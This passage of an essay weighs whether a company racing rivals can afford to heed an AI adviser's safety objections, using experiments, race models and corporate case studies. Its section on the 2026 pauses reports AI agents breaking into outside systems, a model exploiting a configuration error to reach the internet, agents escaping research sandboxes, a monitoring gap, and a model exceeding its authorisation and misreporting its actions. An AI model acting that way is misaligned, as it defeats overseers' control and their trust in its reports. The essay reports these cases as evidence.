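In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar game online. They paired up participants, each playing a company, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, choosing SAFE moved a player one step and choosing UNSAFE moved them one and a half. UNSAFE also paid more immediately. If only one player chose it, that player got 2.4 units and the other got 0.6. If both chose it, they got 2 units each, compared with 1 each if both chose SAFE.

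A race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner, but not the loser, could then suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of UNSAFE choices multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

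A tiny lead was worth a great deal here too. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose SAFE would earn 59 units each. If one of them switched to UNSAFE once, that player would finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, a single UNSAFE choice carried a 10% risk of a setback, so the player who switched would earn about 99 units on average. But if both players chose UNSAFE every time, they would average only about 7 units each.

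Players chose UNSAFE 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that their willingness to gamble in a separate task would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players took significantly more risks than the others.

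The clearest pattern was players responding to their opponent's choices. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose UNSAFE more than doubled if the opponent had just done so. In another, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The paper's title rests on weaker evidence. Players who were ahead were less likely to choose UNSAFE after a round in which both had been safe. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen UNSAFE themselves, the estimate went in the opposite direction. The researchers had not planned these analyses, and they caution against interpreting the associations as causal.

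Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how they would have behaved without one. The stakes were small, the races were short, and only the player could be harmed. Players had no adviser, and the experiment did not separate time spent on a question from speed lost by playing safe. SAFE slowed a player by a third in every round, which is closer to the delay from repeated repairs than to three minutes of reading. If the reaction to rivals is real, a manager may find an objection hardest to accept just after hearing that a competitor has taken the same risk.

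### When teams know where they stand

An adviser could readily supply information about rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how such information affects safety. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

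A larger μ makes skill matter more and cutting corners matter less. The teams also feel some enmity, *e*. At 0 they don't mind who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues calculated how much safety each team would choose in equilibrium. They compared three situations, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's.

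When *n* teams know nothing, for example, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. Their formulas give these risks for three sets of assumptions:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% |

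In every column, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. Such a team can't tell whether a particular cut in safety would win the race, so it has little reason to make it. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team knows how close the next team is. It chooses a safety level equal to the gap divided by *e*, up to full safety, so it takes more risk when its lead is narrow.

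Knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. In the last column, where enmity is lower and skill matters little, public knowledge reduces the risk from 78% to 67%. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states racing for a dangerous military technology. In this model, public information is less risky than private information except in highly decisive races, where a small lead in performance greatly improves the odds of winning. States compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close.

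An adviser that tracks competitors could therefore make its own objections easier or harder to follow. Suppose the developer believes the race is even, and following an objection would take a month of repairs. The repairs would lower its chance of winning from 50% to 31%. If the adviser reports that the rival is actually 60 days behind, the developer can make the repairs and still have an 82% chance. If the adviser instead reports that the two are level, and narrows the uncertainty about the gap from 42 days to 10, each day of delay lowers the chance of winning by about four percentage points rather than one, and the same repairs leave the developer with about a 2% chance.

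These models don't show that an adviser should keep quiet about rivals. A private adviser would inform one team while the others stayed ignorant, and none of the three situations covers that case. A team that wrongly believes a rival is close can also rush needlessly, and only information can correct that belief. But information about whether a model is dangerous affects safety differently from information about how near the competitor is, and an adviser that supplies both may weaken its own warning.

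### How restraint can be wise and still lose

Suppose ten companies can take a shortcut that gives each a 50% chance of ruin and makes any survivor faster than a company that declined. Nine take it. If their risks are independent, the chance that all nine are ruined is 0.5⁹, or 0.2%, so 99.8% of the time at least one survives and beats the company that declined.

Declining may still have been the right decision. If the careful company had joined in, it would have been one of ten equal competitors taking the same risk, with about a 10% chance of winning and a 50% chance of ruin. Any company that values its survival at more than a fifth of the prize is better off declining. But the winner will be a company that ignored the danger, and a customer who sees only the winner may conclude that there was no danger.

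The result depends on the risks being independent. If one hidden flaw would ruin all nine companies or none, at least one of them survives only half the time, and the careful company has a real chance of taking over the market.

A company that is losing has a further reason to gamble. *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader in a research race picks the safe technology and the laggard picks the risky one because it has little to lose. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2004) finds that patient competitors play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind.

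In the race between the two developers, a company 60 days behind has an 8% chance of winning. Suppose it can switch to an unproven method that would delay it by another 20 days on average but triple the standard deviation of its finishing date to 90 days. Switching would raise its chance of winning to 20%. An adviser could correctly object that the switch would probably delay the project, but a company that followed this objection would give up more than half its chance of winning.

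Such gambles can also help the leader. Cabral (2000, *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*) showed that a laggard may choose a less promising line of research only because it differs from the leader's. If both followed the same line, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the laggard would stay behind. The less promising line improves the laggard's chance of winning, but on average it widens the gap.

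When dangers are hidden, recklessness can look like skill for years. Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, described how this happens in finance in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005). Investors judge fund managers by how their returns compare with those of other managers. This encourages managers to take tail risks, which are risks of rare but severe losses, because they pay well in years when nothing goes wrong. Managers also have a reason to copy one another, since a manager who makes the same bets as the rest is unlikely to underperform them.

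For example, a fund might earn an extra 1% a year by accepting a 2% annual chance of losing everything. This is a bad bet on average, but the fund has a 90% chance of beating a careful fund five years in a row. By then the careful manager may have lost most of her clients. An adviser that correctly objected to the bet every year would appear to have raised five false alarms.

### Where the reckless lose first

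Reckless companies are less likely to win when they have to rely on luck repeatedly. If the nine companies each take five successive shortcuts, and every shortcut carries a 50% chance of ruin, each company has only a 3% chance of surviving all five. The chance that at least one survives falls to 25%, so the careful company wins three times in four.

Ignoring a danger can also delay a company without ruining it. Suppose the developer acts on three objections and spends 63 days on repairs, while its rival ignores the same three faults. Each fault has some chance of causing a failure before release, and each failure delays the rival by 60 working days.

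| Chance that an ignored fault causes a failure before release | Developer's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 35% | 49% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 80% | 91% |

At about 35%, the repairs take as much time as they save, and above that the careful company is more likely to win. Han and colleagues likewise found that safe companies take over their population once disaster is likely enough. Software that crashes as soon as engineers start building on it is this kind of danger, because the crashes are private, frequent and quick to appear.

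Of the kinds of objection described earlier, only a warning about a private risk can make up for the delay in this way. False alarms and objections that protect only strangers win back no days. The private risk must also materialize during the race. If the rival's faults come to light a year after release, they may bankrupt it then, but they don't slow it down during the race, so the developer's chance of releasing first remains 7%.

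## Firms that held back, and firms that overrode a warning

Some companies have had to choose between keeping pace with rivals and acting on a warning, and a few left enough records to compare the time the warning took with the losses from acting on it. These warnings came from employees, laboratory tests, computer simulations and, in 2026, AI systems that misbehaved during training, but none came from an AI adviser. The cases are still relevant because a company that drops or postpones a project gives up the same thing whoever advised it to.

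No single case can show what would have happened if the company had chosen differently. The sample is also lopsided, because investigators write reports about warnings that were overridden before a disaster, while warnings overridden without consequence are rarely recorded. Executives whose companies held back and then failed also rarely give interviews about it.

### Two chatbots that stayed in the laboratory

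Google already had LaMDA, a capable language model for conversation, when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Google employees then asked at a company meeting whether they had missed an opportunity, "considering we've had Lamda for a while", according to a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2022). Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that Google's technology had similar capabilities. According to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, they said a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because a chatbot that gave plausible but wrong answers could damage its reputation.

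Google must have learned quickly that its chatbot technology could state falsehoods confidently, since a few conversations with such a system are usually enough to show it. Waiting did the company more harm, because it gave up its chance to be first and still suffered some of the embarrassment it had waited to avoid. By March 2023, Microsoft had put ChatGPT's technology into its search engine Bing, and Google's answer, Bard, had been through what Mollman (2023) described in Fortune as a "demoralizing" demonstration.

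The setback was temporary, at least in model performance. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 on an index that combines many tests of AI models, two points below OpenAI's best model, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, also held back, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said on a podcast that the company had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out but chose not to release it, for fear of starting an arms race that would leave too little time for safety. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him as calling the decision "very commercially expensive". Claude came out in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT, and NDTV reports that Anthropic lost its lead in the market because of the decision.

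Amodei was speaking years later, and the story makes his company look good, but Anthropic did express the worry behind it at the time. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published in the month of Claude's release, compared AI's possible impact to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions and said the company was not confident that it would go well.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic's restraint made anyone safer. OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway, and other companies hurried to respond. If people at OpenAI had already heard how good Claude was, as some outsiders suspected, keeping it private may not even have reduced the pressure on them. Anthropic would then have put itself at a disadvantage by holding back while a rival took much the same step.

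Anthropic grew quickly despite the delay. According to *The AI Landscape* (2026), its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. An earlier launch might have made it much richer, or might have exposed a small company to a failure it couldn't handle.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that OpenAI had since paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. The pause lasted two weeks and applied to training that prepares models for release. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests. Anthropic said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security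 efforts*, that it had paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, suspending training of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found several ways out, including previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Engineers repaired the flaws and tightened the network restrictions, and training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

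Those agents come closest to an AI adviser in any of these cases, but their task was to break out of a system, not to comment on a decision. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that people at METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

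Eleven days is about 6% of a six-month project. Those days covered both the investigation and the repairs, so they can't be divided neatly into time spent on review and time spent acting on the warning. But the warning was the model's escape, and OpenAI didn't have to wait for advice to learn of it.

At the end of September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its flagship model that it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond what it was authorised to do without checking back, and sometimes misreported what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment.

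OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. It had originally planned to release a new flagship in October, so its customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer, depending on the planned date. OpenAI would presumably have tested the model before release anyway, so most of this delay came from acting on the results.

The earlier calculation for two evenly matched developers assumed a race with a single finish, in which a delay of this length would lower the delayed developer's chance of finishing first from 50% to between 22% and 39%. OpenAI and its rivals, however, release new models every few weeks or months, and a company that misses one release can catch up with the next.

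### Rankings, revenue and valuations afterwards

OpenAI was near the top of the rankings both before and after it shelved the model. On 3 September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) placed OpenAI's flagship five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The two models tied when Artificial Analysis revised its index four days later, in *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's model led by 166 to 164 on a different index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked the new GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

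OpenAI probably fell behind its competitors for part of the autumn. On the scale used in November, the old GPT-6 Astra scored 57, below Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. GPT-6.2 Astra then scored 62. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have brought some of that five-point gain, OpenAI went without that improvement for several weeks. It still had a new product to sell, the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, which it had already priced.

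OpenAI is private and doesn't publish quarterly accounts, so the effect on its revenue is unclear. Investors' valuations are a rough substitute. *The AI Landscape* cites a Financial Times report of 31 October that OpenAI had cut its fundraising target from $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion to about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that the company had postponed its stock market listing until the following year.

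The sharp fall in share prices that month could easily account for the $150 billion drop in OpenAI's valuation, so these figures alone don't show that shelving the model caused it. By 30 October the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, was about 10% below its peak. Anthropic hadn't shelved a flagship model, yet some investors cut their valuation of it from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026).

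Anthropic's revenue is better documented because the company filed its accounts before listing its shares. It took in $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and about $11.6 billion in the second. In the third quarter, which included its pause, it took in about $17 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Quarterly growth slowed from about 145% to 47%, and the company went from an operating profit in the second quarter to a loss in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term contracts for computing power.

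These figures are a poor measure of how much harm the pause did, because stopping some training in August affects the models a company can sell months later and has little effect on sales of those it already offers. Rankings are more informative, and Anthropic's newest model ranked first in November.

The visible penalty for pausing may also have been small because the two leading companies paused in the same summer. If OpenAI lost two weeks of training and Anthropic lost several weeks on part of its training, neither gained as much on the other as it would have if only the other had paused.

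It is also unclear how much the delay improved safety. The prominent AI blogger Zvi writes in his review, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, that the replacement model "seems pretty misaligned" and that most users' reactions were negative. He complains that it often misjudges what the user wanted and goes beyond the task, which resembles one of OpenAI's reasons for shelving the previous model. His impressions can't establish that OpenAI failed to fix the fault, but if it did fail, its customers waited for little benefit.

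### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities in its models, used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

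Anthropic's new policy is built around plans for safety work and published reports on risk, but it drops the unconditional promise to stop if the company finds a danger. This is good evidence that the company feared the cost of stopping rather than the cost of looking for dangers. The day after the policy took effect, Tech Newsday reported Amodei's remark about the expensive decision of 2022.

Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow Anthropic's product releases or limit how it makes money from its most capable models.

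The new condition, that the company have a significant lead, may rarely be met. In September 2026, Anthropic was five points ahead of OpenAI, level with it or two points behind, depending on the index. The promise binds nobody while the leaders are this close. Even so, Anthropic paused some of its training that summer. A company may be willing to stop part of its work for a few weeks but unwilling to promise in advance that it will stop everything for as long as a problem lasts.

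### How many months a leader could spend

If a company has a lead, it can spend some of it on safety and still finish first. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sketches how much time might be available under different political conditions. With strong international cooperation (Plan A), there might be ten years for safety work. If the US government secured the time without such cooperation (Plan B), there might be one to three years. In Plan C, a leading AI company spends its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, the company's leaders offer little support, and a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power.

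These numbers come from scenarios, and nobody has measured how much of a lead a company would really give up. But they show the scale on which people planning for such a race are thinking. In Redwood Research's plan for an imaginary AI developer called Magma, a coordinated pause of more than four months counts as a long one.

The developer from the earlier example could use such a lead to cover its own delays. Plan C gives it between 42 and 189 working days.

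| Delay | Working days | Share of a two-month lead | Share of a nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the adviser and reading its answers | 1.5 | 4% | 1% |
| Reviewing ten objections | 20 | 48% | 11% |
| Three month-long repairs | 63 | 150% | 33% |

Even the shorter lead leaves ample time to consult the adviser. It is also long enough for the reviews, but not for all three repairs. The developer would need a lead of about four months to do everything in the table and still expect to finish level with its rival. A principal with a shorter lead has to choose which objections to act on, and gains nothing by asking fewer questions.

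### A client worth $16 million a year

Archegos Capital Management, the private investment firm of former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang, used money from several banks to make very large bets on shares. A bank that finances such bets asks for margin, a deposit that absorbs the first losses if prices fall. In March 2021 prices fell, Archegos couldn't pay, and Credit Suisse, one of the banks, lost about $5.5 billion.

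The bank's board commissioned an investigation by the law firm Paul, Weiss (2021), which took three months and included more than 80 interviews. It found that the bank had had warnings. Axios' *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management* (2021) lists several units whose job was to watch for this kind of risk, and quotes the investigators' finding that the dangers "were identified and were conspicuous". Archegos had broken many of the bank's limits over the years. Hwang's previous fund had pleaded guilty in an earlier case, and he had been banned from trading in Hong Kong.

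The warnings were already in Credit Suisse's systems, so consulting them would have taken minutes. Acting on them meant demanding more margin or doing less business with the client, who might then have gone to another bank. Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse's Archegos disaster* presents this as the report's central lesson and describes a business "more scared of losing a client" than of the risks the client brought. The bank had even agreed to reduce the margin, and according to Bloomberg, it returned $2.4 billion of collateral to Archegos shortly before the collapse.

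Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion on Archegos, about 344 times the $16 million in revenue it earned from the client in 2020. By the earlier formula for the cost of heeding, dropping Archegos would have been the better bet if the yearly chance of such a loss was above about 0.3%. This estimate is generous to the bank, because it counts all the revenue as profit and assumes that a demand for more margin would have driven the client away. But nobody in 2020 could have known exactly how much a collapse would cost.

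The individual bankers may all have been acting rationally. The team that dealt with Archegos would have felt the loss of a client at once, while the bank's shareholders bore most of the cost of the collapse. Credit Suisse later punished 23 people, removed nine executives and recovered about $70 million in pay, little more than 1% of what it lost. Faster warnings would not have changed these incentives.

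Losing Archegos to a rival would also have cost Credit Suisse little, or even benefited it. If Archegos had moved all its business, the rival would have gained $16 million a year in revenue and taken on the risk. Bloomberg notes that the collapse cost Credit Suisse far more than it cost its Wall Street competitors. UBS took over Credit Suisse in 2023, but Archegos was at most one of the causes, since the bank had by then suffered other scandals and a flight of deposits.

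### The cement test on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded. Ingersoll, Locke and Reavis (2012), in *BP and the Deepwater Horizon Disaster of 2010*, count 11 dead and 17 injured among the 126 workers on board. The cement that was supposed to keep oil and gas out of the bottom of the well had failed.

There had been earlier warnings. Halliburton, which supplied the cement, had found in tests in the preceding weeks that it was unstable, according to Claims Journal (2010). The law firm Siskinds quotes a mid-April BP plan review that described the cement job as unlikely to succeed, and says Halliburton had predicted severe gas flow problems. BP also decided to use fewer centralizers, which keep the pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement flows evenly around it. One official had written "I do not like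 this" about the ten hours it would take to install more.

BP could have checked the finished cement job with a cement bond log, in which an instrument lowered into the well tests whether the cement has sealed properly. The test would have taken 9 to 12 hours. A crew from the contractor Schlumberger was on the rig that morning to run it, but BP told them they weren't needed, and they left. Schlumberger would have charged $128,000, and the rig reportedly cost BP up to $1 million a day.

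| | Time | Cost to BP |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's fee for the test | 9 to 12 hours | $128,000 |
| Rig time during the test | the same hours | $375,000 to $500,000 |
| Rig time for a repair, if it took five days | 5 days | $5 million |
| Charge against BP's earnings after the disaster | – | $32.2 billion |

The five days are an assumption, since the length of a repair depends on what is wrong. If it took five days, acting on a bad result would have cost about eight to ten times as much as getting the result. Both costs are tiny compared with the $32.2 billion, which leaves out much of the harm to other people.

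The comparison relies on hindsight, because BP knew only that a blowout was possible. If the chance was one in a thousand, and the test would have prevented half of such disasters, the test was worth about $16 million to BP, or at least 25 times its price. It would have been worth buying even if BP cared only about its own money.

A bond log might not have saved the rig, though. According to an article in HuffPost, bond logs are often inconclusive in the first hours, before the cement has gained strength. Bad cement jobs are also common, according to the article, and engineers have several ways to repair them. Later that day, the crew accepted a bad pressure test result as a good one, so they might have misread a bond log too. The National Oil Spill Commission, which investigated for the US president, blamed a series of missteps and "an overall failure of management" rather than one omitted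 check.

### Avoiding a check for fear of its result

The contractors may have been sent home because a bad result would have meant days of repairs. Psychologists call this information avoidance. For example, a patient might put off a blood test that takes only a few minutes because the result could mean an operation.

Good's theorem on free information may not apply here, because a manager may not be free to ignore a bad test result once it is on record. Her superiors may order a repair, and if she goes ahead and there is an accident, a court will probably judge her more harshly than if she hadn't known. Asking therefore changes the consequences of going ahead, which violates one of the theorem's premises.

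A quick test can therefore look slow to a manager who is judged only on her schedule. If the test takes half a day, has a 20% chance of a bad result, and a bad result forces a five-day repair, she loses a day and a half on average, and only a third of that is the test itself. Even an instant test would delay her by a day on average, so she might still skip it. The repair is easily worth five days to the owner of the well, who would also bear the cost of an explosion.

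BP's records don't show that anyone reasoned this way. After the decision on centralizers, one official wrote that it was done and would "probably be fine", which sounds more like overconfidence than fear. The objection to spending ten hours suggests that time alone could deter people. But people who avoid a test because they dread the answer rarely say so in an email, so the lack of written evidence doesn't rule out that motive.

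Credit Suisse had a different problem. Its systems had already identified the risks without the bankers having to ask, but the bankers ignored the warning. At both companies, even an instant warning could have failed if people refused to act on it.

Organisations sometimes look for bad news. During its September pause, OpenAI set agents to search for more flaws, although each one they found could have kept training stopped for longer. The company had already admitted that something was wrong, and its engineers couldn't confidently restart without knowing what else was wrong. On the Deepwater Horizon, by contrast, work was still going ahead, and a bad result would have been the reason to stop it.

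## Designing advisers whose objections can be followed

Credit Suisse already had warnings about Archegos, so a faster adviser would not have saved it $5.5 billion. It might have avoided the loss if acting on the warnings had meant giving up less. The builders of an AI adviser choose how fast it answers, when it objects, what it proposes instead and whose losses it mentions. The last three choices do more than speed to determine whether a principal in a race can follow its objections without falling too far behind.

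### When more speed stops helping

Making an AI adviser faster helps until its answers reliably arrive before the decision, but further speed adds little. Penda's clinicians needed a reply within seconds, and an agent that asks at thousands of steps needs one even sooner. In the developer's six-month project, halving the time the AI takes to answer would save 50 minutes, while halving the time people spend on each objection would save ten working days.

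A slower adviser could shorten the project. If each answer takes ten minutes instead of 30 seconds, the 200 answers add at most four working days. Each objection takes two days to review, so the slower adviser makes up for this delay if the extra computation removes two false alarms from the ten objections. If the adviser works in the background, removing one would usually be enough.

Quick, free advice does have a drawback, because people may not take it seriously. Gino (2008), in *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, asked 73 students to estimate the dates of events in American history, then let them revise their estimates with another student's answers to hand. She measured how much weight they gave the advice:

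Weight = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

A student who ignored the advice gave it a weight of 0, and one who adopted it gave it a weight of 1. Since the advisers knew no more than the students, the best weight was about 0.5 on average. When the advice was free, 95% of students took it and gave it a weight of 0.46. When it cost $4 for a set of 15 questions, 56% bought it and gave it a weight of 0.72. In a second experiment, participants couldn't refuse the advice or the fee, and they gave free advice a weight of 0.42 and paid advice a weight of 0.62.

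The results give a company little reason to charge its departments for consulting the adviser. If the students who declined the advice count as giving it no weight, the average weight across all students was 0.44 for free advice and 0.40 for paid advice. The fee made buyers give the advice more weight, probably too much, and made many other students decline it.

These exact figures deserve caution because a Harvard investigation concluded that Gino had manipulated data in at least four of her studies, which she denies (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). She has posted no statement on Many Co-Authors' *Living #136*, a web page where she could explain the origin of the data in the 2008 paper. *Paying is believing* (Robalo and Sayag, 2018) separately supports the basic effect, finding that people relied more on identical information when it had cost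 them something.

Making people think before they see the answer looks more promising than a fee. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions, about a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion at once, while others had to decide for themselves first, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds.

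When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time. Those who faced one of the obstacles followed it 48% of the time, and their accuracy across all the questions was no worse. The obstacles were only a partial remedy, since people who faced one found the right ingredient on 27% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 49% for people with no AI. The three obstacles didn't differ reliably from one another, so the experiment can't show that waiting in particular helps.

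An adviser could answer in seconds but still make people pause before they read a serious objection. It might first ask a manager to write down her own estimate of the danger. If that takes five minutes, ten such objections would take 50 minutes of her time over the whole project.

### When the adviser should object

An adviser that mentions every conceivable danger creates endless reviews, and one that waits for certainty is useless. The right point between them depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the chance that an action does harm. *C* is the cost of heeding an objection to an action that would have been harmless, and *L* is the loss that heeding avoids if the action would have done harm. On average, heeding saves *pL* and gives up (1 − *p*)*C*. The adviser should object when the saving is larger:

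*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

This is the break-even point of the earlier formula for the cost of heeding, with *C* in place of the gain *G*. If *C* is 10 and *L* is 1,000, the threshold is 10/1,010, or about 1%. If *C* is 500, it is 500/1,500, or about 33%. The same 5% chance of harm therefore justifies an objection when *C* is 10 but not when it is 500.

Some changes, such as most repairs, cost the same whether or not the danger was real. For these, the threshold is *C*/*L*, which is still 1% in the cheap case but rises to 50% in the expensive one.

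Finding a cheaper way to avoid the harm lowers the threshold, so the adviser can warn more often without making the principal worse off. The table divides 1,000 proposals into three groups. Each proposal would cause a loss of 1,000 if it went wrong. At first the only remedy is to drop the proposal, which costs 500. Then the adviser finds a change that removes the danger and costs 10.

| Number of proposals | Chance of harm | Average benefit per objection if heeding costs 500 | Average benefit per objection if heeding costs 10 |
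|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 100 | 394 |
| 80 | 5% | −425 | 40.5 |
| 900 | 0.2% | −497 | −8 |

When following an objection costs 500, the adviser should object only to the 20 most dangerous proposals, for a total benefit of 2,000. When the cost is 10, it should object to 100, for a total benefit of 11,120. The principal gains more than five times as much even though the share of false alarms rises from 60% to 88%, so a high rate of false alarms is a bad sign only if each one costs a lot to follow.

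Reviewing objections adds to that expense. If people spend *R* on reviewing each objection before they heed it, the threshold rises to (*C* + *R*)/(*C* + *L*). With *C* at 10 and *R* at 50, the threshold is about 6%, so the 80 proposals with a 5% chance of harm no longer justify an objection. Shorter reviews therefore save time and let the adviser raise dangers it would otherwise have to leave unmentioned.

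Nobody knows *p* precisely. An adviser may be unable to tell a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance, which matters when the threshold is 1%. Precision matters less when the threshold is far from the estimate. If following an objection costs 500, for example, the adviser can stay silent about any danger it puts between 0.5% and 5%. The principal usually knows *C* better than the adviser does, so an objection should include the adviser's figures for *p*, *C* and *L* for the principal to correct. A loss that would bankrupt the company should count for more than its size in dollars, because the company couldn't make it up later.

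An adviser can interrupt only for dangers above the threshold without hiding its minor concerns. It can leave those where the principal can look them up, as AI Consult did with its yellow bell.

### A cheaper change, its price and a way to settle the matter

When an adviser only says to stop, the principal has to work out how long the stop will last, and that uncertainty is often what makes the instruction frightening. An objection is more useful when the adviser proposes the change that deals with the danger with the least delay or expense, says how many days or how much money it will take, and identifies the evidence that would settle the question.

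In the developer's case, the adviser could point out that the new model behaved oddly in 2 of 40 tests. It could propose giving the model access to a copy of the company's systems for three days, which might take one engineer's time, while another engineer repeats the tests. A fault that appears once in 20 runs will show up at least once in 60 runs about 95% of the time. If 60 runs are clean, management can be fairly confident that the fault is gone or much rarer than it looked. This gives management a specific question to settle instead of an open-ended debate about whether the model is safe.

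Forethought's sketch of deep briefing includes something similar. The system gathers missing information itself where that is easy. Otherwise, it works out what finding the information would take and lists this among the options.

The adviser may propose the easiest change that people are likely to accept, even if it doesn't work, so it should state how much danger the change leaves. *L* in the rule is only the harm that the change avoids. If the change avoids half of a harm of 1,000, *L* is 500 and the threshold doubles to about 2%. A change that removes none of the danger never justifies an objection, however easy it is.

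A ready-made solution can also discourage people from looking for a better one. The chess players who received a move from the AI thought less about the moves that followed, and people in the meal experiment often accepted wrong suggestions. The adviser could first describe the danger and ask the engineers how they would deal with it, then show its own proposal. This adds review time, so it makes most sense when the proposed change is expensive.

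### Objecting before the commitment

Following an objection usually costs more as a project advances. Changing a training plan on Monday might cost the developer 10, but a month later, once the company has rented the computers and announced a date, the same change might cost 500. By the rule above, a danger with a 5% probability justifies an objection on Monday but not a month later.

Early objections are worth raising even if nearly all of them are false. If one in 20 is right, following all 20 at the planning stage loses 190 to false alarms but avoids a loss of 1,000. Following them after the commitment loses 9,500 to false alarms and avoids the same loss.

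An early plan contains less detail, however, so the adviser's estimates will be worse. Plans also change, and people may spend time reading the adviser's answers about ten versions that nobody carries out. A reasonable compromise is to consult it just before each step that makes the plan much harder to reverse, such as signing a contract, starting an expensive run or promising customers a release date. Principals can help by splitting large commitments. A developer that rents computers for one month with an option to extend pays more per hour than it would on a year's contract, but it can act on an objection in week four without wasting the remaining months' rent.

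### Whose loss is at stake

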